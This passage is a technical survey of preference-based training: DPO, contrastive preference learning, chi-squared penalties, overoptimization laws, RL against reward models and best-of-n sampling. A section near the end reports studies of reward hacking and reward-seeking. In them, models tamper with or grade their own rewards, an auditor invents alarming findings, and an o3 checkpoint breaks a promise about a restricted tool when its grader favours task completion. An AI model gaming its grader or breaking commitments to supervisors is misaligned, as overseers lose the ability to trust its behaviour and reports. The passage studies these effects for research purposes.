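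The experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks and recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. The preference labels came from a fully trained expert policy's regret estimates. The main baseline, P-IQL, learned a reward model and then ran offline reinforcement learning on it.

- When the policy received the simulator's state and each clip appeared in one comparison, contrastive preference learning beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks.
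- When it received camera images and the researchers compared every pair of clips, it beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one. With one comparison per clip, the two were about level.
- On images it trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, against 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for P-IQL.
- PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, did not consistently do better, although it collected 3.84 million extra steps of experience.

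The simulated labels followed the regret model that contrastive preference learning assumes, so the results with human labels are more informative. With only 100 or 500 human labels per dataset, the method scored 109 on one hopping-robot dataset, against 89 and 87 for two reinforcement-learning baselines. On one walking-robot dataset, it scored 48, against 72 and 77 for the baselines. Hejna and colleagues suspect that those labels don't follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance.

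*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) extends the method to safety. People compare clips and also mark each one as safe or unsafe. Training fits the policy to the preferences under a constraint that raises its log-probabilities, relative to a reference policy, on safe clips and lowers them on unsafe ones. The usual alternative learns a reward model and a cost model, then optimizes reward under a cost constraint, so errors in both models can accumulate over a long task. In continuous control tests, the direct method outperformed even safe reinforcement learning algorithms that were given the true rewards and costs.

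### Each token as an action with a value

*From r to Q* applies the same idea to language models one token at a time. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a number for every candidate, called a logit, and turns these numbers into probabilities. With β as the temperature, the best policy under a KL penalty has the same form:

π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β)

The logits, multiplied by β, can therefore be read as Q-values, which estimate the total reward from the rest of the answer, including the KL penalty. A model that samples its next token acts on these learned values without searching.

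The implicit reward of one token then has a simple meaning:

β log[π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(next state) − V(s)

The right-hand side is an advantage. When the advantages are summed over the tokens of an answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The value of the prompt is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels too, which gives the ordinary DPO loss. A designer can therefore get a judgment of every token by training only on labels for whole answers.

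A DPO-trained model scored two summaries of a post about a job offer, the second deliberately altered to give a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The token scores changed at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the point. The mathematics is also weaker evidence of foresight than it may seem, because the logits of any language model, trained or not, are the optimal Q-values for some reward, though that reward may be strange.

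If the logits are action values, searching for a likely answer is also searching for a high-scoring one. Beam search does this by keeping several partial answers and extending the most probable. Keeping five partial answers raised the win rate, how often a judge preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the answers extremely long and lowered the win rate, which suggests that search can overoptimize a score even when it comes from the logits rather than a separate reward model.

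### Overoptimization without a reward model

Overoptimization also occurs in direct methods without any search. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries. They used seven values of β and three losses: DPO; SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1; and IPO, which penalizes any departure from a margin of 1. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones on 256 new prompts.

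For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. With a weak KL penalty, the best results came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest were less prone to deterioration and showed little or no decline with IPO. IPO may be steadier because DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is.

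A curve from earlier work on separate reward models fitted the results well:

win rate ≈ d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so this formula is not the only one that fits the data well. These models are small by current standards, and the trend with size is a reason not to apply the numbers to larger ones.

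A designer can't easily tell from the training data when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit reward predicted labels had little or no relation to the win rate. Labellers tend to favour longer answers, and models exploit this. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline.

With a separate reward model, the policy produces new answers during training, and the reward model may overrate some of them. DPO never scores new answers during training, so the explanation must be different. Its loss depends only on the gap between two labelled answers. In the worked example, the chosen answer's log-probability could fall by 3 and the rejected one's by 6, and the margin would still be 0.3. Probabilities add up to one, so the lost probability goes to other answers, and the labels don't determine which.

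Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues use an example with three possible answers to show that DPO's loss can be at its lowest even when the policy mostly gives an answer nobody has labelled. One labeller prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and the third is unlabelled. If the reference policy gives the first two equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% therefore give the same loss as 1%, 1% and 98%. In a small artificial task with one labelled pair, DPO and the two other losses tested all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, although the DPO results varied considerably between runs.

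Some decline in the chosen answers' probability is normal. *From r to Q* points out that the average implicit reward of the reference policy's answers equals −β · KL(π₀ ‖ π), which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policies differ. Designers often train the reference policy to imitate the chosen answers, so those answers tend to lose probability during DPO. In the experiments on summaries, the win rate improved at first as this happened, then fell. The policy improves by moving probability to new answers, but it gets worse if it moves too much.

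Contrastive preference learning has the same weakness, and Hejna and colleagues counter it by giving the rejected clip a weight below one. Raising the probability of both clips then lowers the loss, so training favours policies that stay close to the data.

### A stronger penalty for leaving the data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak. A reward model is least reliable on answers that the reference policy seldom gives, because few of them receive labels. The penalty should therefore rise steeply as answers become rarer, but KL depends only on the logarithm of π/π₀. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

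χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] − 1, averaged over the answers that π gives

The table compares the two for a policy that always gives one particular answer.

| How often the reference policy gives that answer | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

With β = 0.1, the KL penalty for always giving an answer that appears about once in a million samples is only 1.4 points, so a slightly larger scoring error would outweigh it. The chi-squared penalty would be about 100,000 points.

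Chi-squared preference optimization changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm with a function that reflects a mixture of the two divergences. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence, repeating the derivation gives an implicit reward of

β · [π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)]

In the worked example, the new function gives the same policy implicit rewards of 0.94 and −0.06 and a predicted preference of 73% instead of 57%, so the policy has to change less to fit the labels. If the rejected answer's probability stays the same, reaching a prediction of 95% with DPO requires making the chosen answer about two trillion times as likely as under the reference policy, compared with 26 times with the new function.

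Huang and colleagues prove that, with the chi-squared method, the number of labels needed to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. With DPO, it can depend on the worst-covered policy that training might produce. Adding a cloning term to DPO, another proposed remedy, doesn't give the same guarantee for general policies. The chi-squared guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve it for general preferences.

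The new function alone doesn't stop the policy from putting 98% of the probability on the third answer in the three-answer example, because the loss still compares only the two labelled answers. But if the reference policy rarely gives the third answer, that probability now implies an enormous implicit reward, so limiting implicit rewards to a plausible range would rule it out. The penalty also applies to rare answers that are excellent, so protecting against errors this way sacrifices some possible improvement.

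Collecting more labels addresses the lack of data directly. Huang and colleagues note that asking for new feedback on the policy's own answers during training reduces overoptimization, but is often too expensive. DAgger applies the same idea to cloning by having the expert correct the learner in the states it actually reaches.

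## Training a policy against a reward model with reinforcement learning

People cannot label every answer a policy produces during training, but a reward model can score millions of them. Reinforcement learning uses those scores to improve the policy's behaviour, in effect doing the planning during training, and the finished policy then acts without using the reward model.

### How training does the work of planning

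In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. The algorithm then makes the actions in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, each sampled action moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

(G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the return from that action onwards, b is a baseline (usually an estimate of the state's value), and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that raises the action's log-probability fastest. Averaged over many samples, G − b is the action's advantage under the current policy. An action gets credit even for benefits that come much later, so the policy can learn to favour actions with delayed benefits without comparing futures at run time.

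In the two-step example, a policy that starts by choosing Careful and Quick equally often earns an average total of 2.5. Careful earns 3, above that average, so training makes it more likely even though its immediate reward is 0. If one parameter controls the choice and the step size is 1, the probability of Careful rises to 56% after one average update and 90% after thirteen, and the finished policy just picks Careful.

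Training finds errors in the reward model in the same way. Suppose the policy picks the overrated odd plan 1% of the time, as the reference policy did earlier. A batch of 1,000 plans contains about ten odd ones, and each beats the average learned total by 3.46, compared with 0.46 for Careful. Careful gains more at first because it is much more common, but without a KL penalty the odd plan eventually becomes the policy's main choice. A batch of 20 would contain no odd plan 82% of the time, and so would not reinforce it. Training can exploit only the plans the policy samples, whereas an exhaustive planner checks them all. But a planner stops choosing the odd plan as soon as a designer corrects the reward model, while a trained policy keeps choosing it until someone retrains it.

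### How far back the credit goes

A preference-trained reward model usually gives one score when the answer ends, which Sun and van der Schaar describe as a sparse and noisy reward. The algorithm has to divide the credit among hundreds or thousands of tokens. PPO trains a second network to predict the final score from each partial answer, so a token that raises the prediction gets more credit than one that leaves it unchanged. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice for reasoning tasks, omits this network and samples several answers to a prompt. It gives every token in an answer the same credit, which is the answer's score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, every token in the correct answers gets +1, including any false start that the model later corrected.

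Ordinary chatbot training assigns credit only within a single reply, so any benefit in later turns counts only if the reward model's score already includes it. Extending credit across turns would require a real or simulated user to supply the rest of the conversation.

Reinforcement learning for agents that use tools over many steps assigns credit across a whole task. If an agent's program passes its tests at the end, the update also reinforces opening a useful file fifty steps earlier. Such training is now a large part of language-model training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes reinforcement learning across about a million environments and estimates that, on balance, it now uses more computation than pretraining. Much of it uses verifiable rewards, where a program such as a test suite, instead of a reward model, scores the output. Assigning credit across more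 steps lets agents learn multi-step strategies, including harmful ones, which is why MONA deliberately limits how far back credit reaches.

### Comparison with direct preference training

In practice, reinforcement learning against a reward model usually gives better results than direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and the sampling. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods have the same solution under ideal conditions, where the reward models and policies can express the same set of scores and optimization is exact. This holds however many labels there are and whatever they cover. Reinforcement learning can even look wasteful, because neither the reward model nor sampling from the policy adds information about people's preferences beyond the labels.

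Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of sampling by training offline and online policies with the same IPO loss. The offline policy learned from a fixed set of labelled answers. The online policy learned from its own new answers, ranked by a preference model fitted to the same labels. Another preference model judged the results in place of people. On four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat, both kinds of policy improved and then got worse as they moved away from the reference policy. The online policies generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset, although the gap was smaller for harmlessness and chat. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and one for the online method, so uneven tuning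 is unlikely to explain the result.

Tang and colleagues could not convincingly explain the gap between online and offline training by the coverage or quality of answers, the type of loss or the size of the policy. Offline policies were better than online ones at identifying which of two labelled answers people preferred, but worse at writing answers. Offline training improved when the dataset contained answers close to what the starting policy would write, which imitates the first stage of online training. The models were not state of the art even in 2024, so the gap may be a different size in current ones.

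Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy PPO can reach through a reward model fitted to the labels also minimizes DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other solutions that PPO can't reach. As in the earlier three-answer example, a policy can minimize DPO's loss while mostly giving an answer that nobody has labelled. If the reference policy never gives that answer, the KL penalty for giving it is infinite, so PPO avoids it.

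Real language models give almost every answer some probability, so the KL penalty discourages strange answers without excluding them. It matters more in practice that PPO, unlike DPO, computes the penalty on answers the policy is currently producing, whether or not they are labelled. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, both DPO and the learned reward model overrated some unlabelled responses. DPO raised the probability of some of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while the KL penalty kept PPO from following the reward model's mistakes.

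PPO also beat DPO in all of Xu and colleagues' tests on language models, which ranged from dialogue to code. They attribute much of PPO's performance to normalizing the advantages, using large batches and slowly updating the reference policy. Weak tuning of PPO may therefore explain why DPO had often won in academic comparisons. On competition programming problems, where a system writes 1,000 programs and submits ten, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4%, against 16.4% for the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. The two systems used different base models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

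Swamy and colleagues argue that the gap arises because judging is often easier than generating. For example, most people can recognize a good summary more easily than they can write one. A simple reward model may therefore be enough to fit the labels, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best for some simple reward.

An invented example shows how much this could help. With 100 prompts and ten possible answers to each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ policies that choose one answer per prompt. If people's judgments depend on ten features of an answer, and a reward model either includes each feature or leaves it out, there are only 1,024 reward models and, ties aside, at most 1,024 best policies. The number of examples a learner needs typically grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The natural logarithm is about 230 for the full set of policies and about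 7 for 1,024 candidates.

Swamy and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning keeps its advantage even when the reward model and the policy are equally large networks, because the reward model represents a simpler function, which is easier to learn from the labels. In experiments on summaries, they compared training with and without reinforcement learning, using the same data, starting model and optimizer. They found evidence that none of better regularization, easier computation or wider training data for the reward model explains the advantage alone, but they couldn't rule out that these contribute. If their account is right, reinforcement learning should have little advantage on tasks where recognizing a good answer is as hard as producing it.

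Current practice combines the two routes. Lambert describes post-training as many rounds in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or another language model scores them, and the designer updates the policy with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling (training on the best-scored answers). DPO on new answers is closer to Tang and colleagues' online condition than to DPO as Rafailov and colleagues first described it, so how recently the answers were generated may now matter more than the choice of algorithm.

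### Stronger optimizers and flawed rewards

A policy that can find good behaviour nobody demonstrated can also find flaws in its reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studied this in simulated tasks such as traffic control, using deliberately flawed rewards. It varied the agents' capability through network size, training length and the precision of actions and observations. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and in some cases the true reward fell abruptly once capability passed a threshold. The experiments show that stronger optimization can expose a flaw that weaker agents miss, but not that the agents represented the reward or aimed at it, since an agent can learn a high-scoring habit without doing either.

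*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with loopholes, including ones that let a language model tamper with its reward or grade itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

The form of the reward can make exploitation harder. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When the reward was a score for how concerning the findings were, the auditor manufactured alarming ones. When the reward was a yes-or-no mark on targets with a planted behaviour, the auditor reported conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to exploit, but the researchers still had to include harmless targets to prevent false alarms. With both changes, a small model scored 72.7 for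 audit quality, against 68.0 for a much larger model without this training.

### When the KL penalty fails

How well a KL penalty protects against a flawed reward model depends partly on how often that model makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

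Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy, except that a small share p of its answers are ones that the reference gives with tiny probability q and the reward model greatly overrates. Then

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Making the overrated answers ten times rarer under the reference policy adds only about 2.3p to the penalty. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of a score above x is 1/x², with a light tail, where it is e⁻ˣ.

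| Share of overrated answers | Their minimum score | Gain in average score, at least about | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.020 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 100,000 |

With the heavy tail, the learned score can rise without limit while the KL divergence falls towards zero, so no value of β prevents the exploitation. True quality stays about the same, because almost all answers are unchanged and the rest score highly only by error. In the exact solution from the first section, the normalizing sum Z(x) becomes infinite, so there is no best policy. The chi-squared penalty does better because it rises much faster than the gain. Before weighting, it is about 100, one million and ten billion in the three rows.

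Kwa and colleagues also prove that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. They tested several open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. The unlimited gains are an idealization, because a real reward model has a maximum score over answers of limited length.

But light tails don't guarantee safety, because real errors are rarely independent of quality. A reward model that favours long answers makes a systematic error that a policy can gradually exploit. In the two-step example, the only error is seven points, but the true result still collapses when β is small.

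### Policies that act on what the grader rewards

Training can teach a policy a habit, such as writing long answers. It could also produce more general behavior, in which the policy works out what its grader would reward and does that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor.

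Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. This model is hacking its reward, but perhaps out of a narrow habit. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. Because it predicts what will score well in a new situation, it could also exploit a flaw that never came up in training, as a run-time planner could.

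Good behaviour doesn't reveal the reason for it, so Højmark and colleagues varied what they taught models about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If each copy writes code in the style its grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. Describing only the grader's preference would have left the result ambiguous, because a model might infer that users share it. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a model might recognize that it was being tested.

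One study measured which parties a model sided with at several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more at later stages than at earlier ones. Comparisons between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The trend therefore seems specific to the grader, although its strength varied between evaluations.

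Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the left-hand column, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and in the right-hand column, as wanting the task finished. Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on whether its grader would reward honesty or finishing the task.

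The researchers also checked the method on models with known tendencies. After gpt-oss-120b learned to hack its rewards in training, its average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Models trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership each sided with the party they were trained to please on short programming tasks. The method seems to detect reward-seeking when it is strong. But the graders in these documents were automatic code graders, so the results are less direct evidence about policies that learn from a model of human preferences.

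Reward-seeking may be hard to train away. A policy that predicts its grader correctly gets full reward, so training has nothing to penalize. If it misbehaves and gets a low score, it may learn only that graders check for that behaviour.

It's unclear how common reward-seeking is. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that could lead a model to score well in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

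The variety of training environments may explain the different results. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates across 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment is useful in about ten of those updates, while working out what each grader rewards can help in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* studies this in a simplified mathematical model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

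Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning setups. The framework could be used to test whether variety in training favours reward-seeking, but it doesn't by itself establish that a particular model has the trait. If the pattern in *Physics of RL* carries over to real training, the million environments that Lambert describes would favour reward-seeking. Less varied training might also explain the result on Olmo 3, though a small replication can miss a real effect.

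## Choosing the best-scored of many samples

Best-of-n samples n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It is the simplest way to search against a reward model at run time. It does not change the policy's parameters, so it works even when a designer can access the policy only through an API. Robot planners can apply the same procedure to sequences of actions.

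Best-of-n is greedy over whole answers. It chooses once among finished candidates and never compares partial answers or later turns of a conversation. With n = 1, the system is just the reference policy. A larger n strengthens the search, so the system increasingly returns whatever the reward model scores highest.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not their size. Let an answer's rank u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. The system returns the highest-ranked of n answers, which multiplies the probability of an answer with rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The very best answers become n times as likely, and no answer gains more than that. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers the system returns gives

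KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This calculation assumes that each answer is rare, so that the n samples are all different. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound in general, although many papers had treated it as exact. If a policy has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most give the better one every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. They also proved that the returned answer outscores a fresh answer from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

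| n | KL divergence, at most | Win rate on the learned score, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

Going from 16 samples to 256 takes 16 times as much computation on every prompt but adds only 2.7 to the KL divergence. Each further doubling of n adds about 0.69, so even a large n leaves the policy fairly close to where it started.

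A small KL divergence can still do harm. In the earlier two-step example, where the reference policy picks the overrated odd plan 1% of the time, best-of-n over whole plans gives these averages:

| n | Share of odd plans | Average learned total | Average true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.54 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 4% | 3.06 | 2.78 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.45 | 2.41 |
| 64 | 47% | 4.42 | 1.10 |
| 256 | 92% | 5.77 | −0.69 |

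Best-of-n with four samples does better than the KL-penalized policy, whose result never exceeded 2.48 in this example. That policy multiplies probabilities by exp(reward/β), so a seven-point error makes the odd plan far more likely. Best-of-n multiplies the odd plan's probability by at most n, however wrong its score is. But with enough samples an odd plan almost always turns up, and the system then picks it.

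### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall systematically. Asking people to judge answers at every strength of optimization would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a policy against the small models, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the large one.

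With d = √KL, these curves fitted the true reward:

best-of-n: gain ≈ d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain ≈ d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gain would peak at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples, and return to zero at 16, or about 24 million samples. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Rafailov and colleagues later found that the second curve also fits direct preference methods.

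With larger reward models, b was smaller, so the true reward fell off more slowly. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Best-of-n selects among answers the reference policy already gives, whereas each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence was unrelated to the reward, so the two methods can reach the same KL divergence with different amounts of optimization. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the learned score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a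 somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues discuss four ways in which selection can go wrong, and link two of them to the fitted curves. One of these is ordinary noise. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scored of 16 answers then has an average score of about 2.5, but half of that is error, so its true quality is about 1.25. With 256 answers, the score is about 4.0 and the true quality 2.0. The score exaggerates the improvement, but true quality does keep rising as more answers are sampled. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares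 this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

Noise of this kind can't explain why the true reward eventually falls. The fall requires the relationship between score and quality to change among the highest-scoring answers. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model that learns to favour length will overrate answers longer than any it was trained on. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to such errors on answers unlike those in the training data.

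These were GPT-3-era models, and the stand-in judge leaves out the mistakes that human labellers make. But the problem hasn't gone away with better reward models. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tested best-of-n with a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. With more samples, the learned score kept rising while accuracy fell.

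### How hard to search with a given number of labels

Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped, but they found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true reward is, up to a constant factor,

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

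Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This share represents how much labels on some prompts help with others.

The proof assumes that the true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution and derives two upper bounds, one of which comes from the KL limit. A policy that chooses without any information about the rewards gets the average reward. By a standard inequality, a policy whose KL divergence from it is at most K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 over that average, for any positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

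The number of labels sets the other upper bound on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels carry no information about other answers, so choosing an answer outside this relevant set gains nothing on average. Even someone who knew the true reward of every labelled answer could do no better than pick the best relevant one, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

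Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to these ceilings. They rank a set of about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. The policy then draws about eᴷ of the relevant answers at random and returns the highest-ranked, which is essentially best-of-n. Label noise changes the constant in the law but not its form.

They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter judge in place of people, reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true reward at any n. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels had no noise, and 95–96% when noise changed about a third of them. Replacing best-of-n with the exponential reweighting formula made little difference.

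The evidence clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, which explained at most about 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest reward model. It distinguishes √(log M) from log M much less well, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. For the smallest reward model they fitted about equally well (explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation without noise), and √(log M) fitted significantly better only for the larger models with noiseless labels. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of more labels on the same prompts.

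If the law holds, the KL limit should be about log(pM). A lower limit leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a higher one adds risk without raising the best achievable result. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 4.6, or 270 samples, and a gain of at most about 3.0σ. A million comparisons support a divergence of about 9.2, or 27,000 samples, and a gain of at most about 4.3σ. A hundred times the labels and computation therefore raise the maximum gain by only about 40%. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the law is more useful for adjusting n as a dataset grows than for choosing n initially.

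### Finding the right n

A designer can't use the learned score to find the best number of samples, n, because the score keeps rising after the true result has begun to fall. Choosing n requires some true outcomes, such as human ratings or checked answers.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It usually rises and then falls, so a designer can search for a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). A low λ makes a single overrated answer less likely to be picked. Their tuning method finds the best n or λ, but it needs the true reward of every sampled answer.

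The method in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one answer with a known outcome per prompt. It weights each recorded answer by how much more often best-of-n would give it, the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ from above. Drawing extra answers and comparing their scores with the recorded answer's is enough to estimate its rank u. With n = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 3.3, and a middling answer gets a weight near zero. For large n, the estimate is noisy because it depends on very few recorded answers. The cautious version therefore picks the n whose improvement over the reference policy has the highest lower confidence bound, and uses a single sample if no bound is positive.

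### Why best-of-n can fail at large n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall through coverage, which measures how well the reference policy's answers include those of some better policy π\*:

C = E[π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], averaged over the answers that π\* gives

C is the chi-squared divergence of π\* from the reference policy, plus one. If π\* always gives an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a hundred, C is 100.

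Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's answers, or more exactly the square root of its mean squared error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of π\* by at most about

C/n + ε√n

ignoring constants and a logarithm. The first term reflects the chance that none of the n samples is as good as an answer from π\*, and it shrinks as n grows. The second reflects the reward model's errors, and it grows. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.20 at n = 100, 0.33 at n = 1,000 and 1.00 at n = 10,000, where it no longer guarantees anything.

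The second term grows because the typical error can be small even when the error on a rare answer is large. Suppose the reward model is right except on one worthless answer, which it gives a perfect score of 1 and which the reference policy produces once in 10,000 samples. The typical error is only 0.01. A system that draws one sample will almost never give this answer, but one that draws 10,000 has a 63% chance of drawing it at least once, and will then return it if nothing else scores as high.

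Huang and colleagues prove that for any large n there are problems on which best-of-n loses roughly ε√n. This is a worst-case result, so a particular reward model may have no such answer. They also prove that no method limited to sampling and scoring answers can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C, which is 0.03 in the example. The bound for best-of-n is about 0.19 even with the best n. Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method could if π\* never makes any single answer much more likely than the reference policy does, but that is a stricter condition than a low average ratio.

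### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The trouble with best-of-n is that n does two jobs. It sets how many good answers the system gets to see and also how strongly errors can influence the choice. Huang and colleagues separate these in a method called inference-time pessimism, which applies the chi-squared penalty from direct preference training at run time. The policy it aims for is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · max{0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β}

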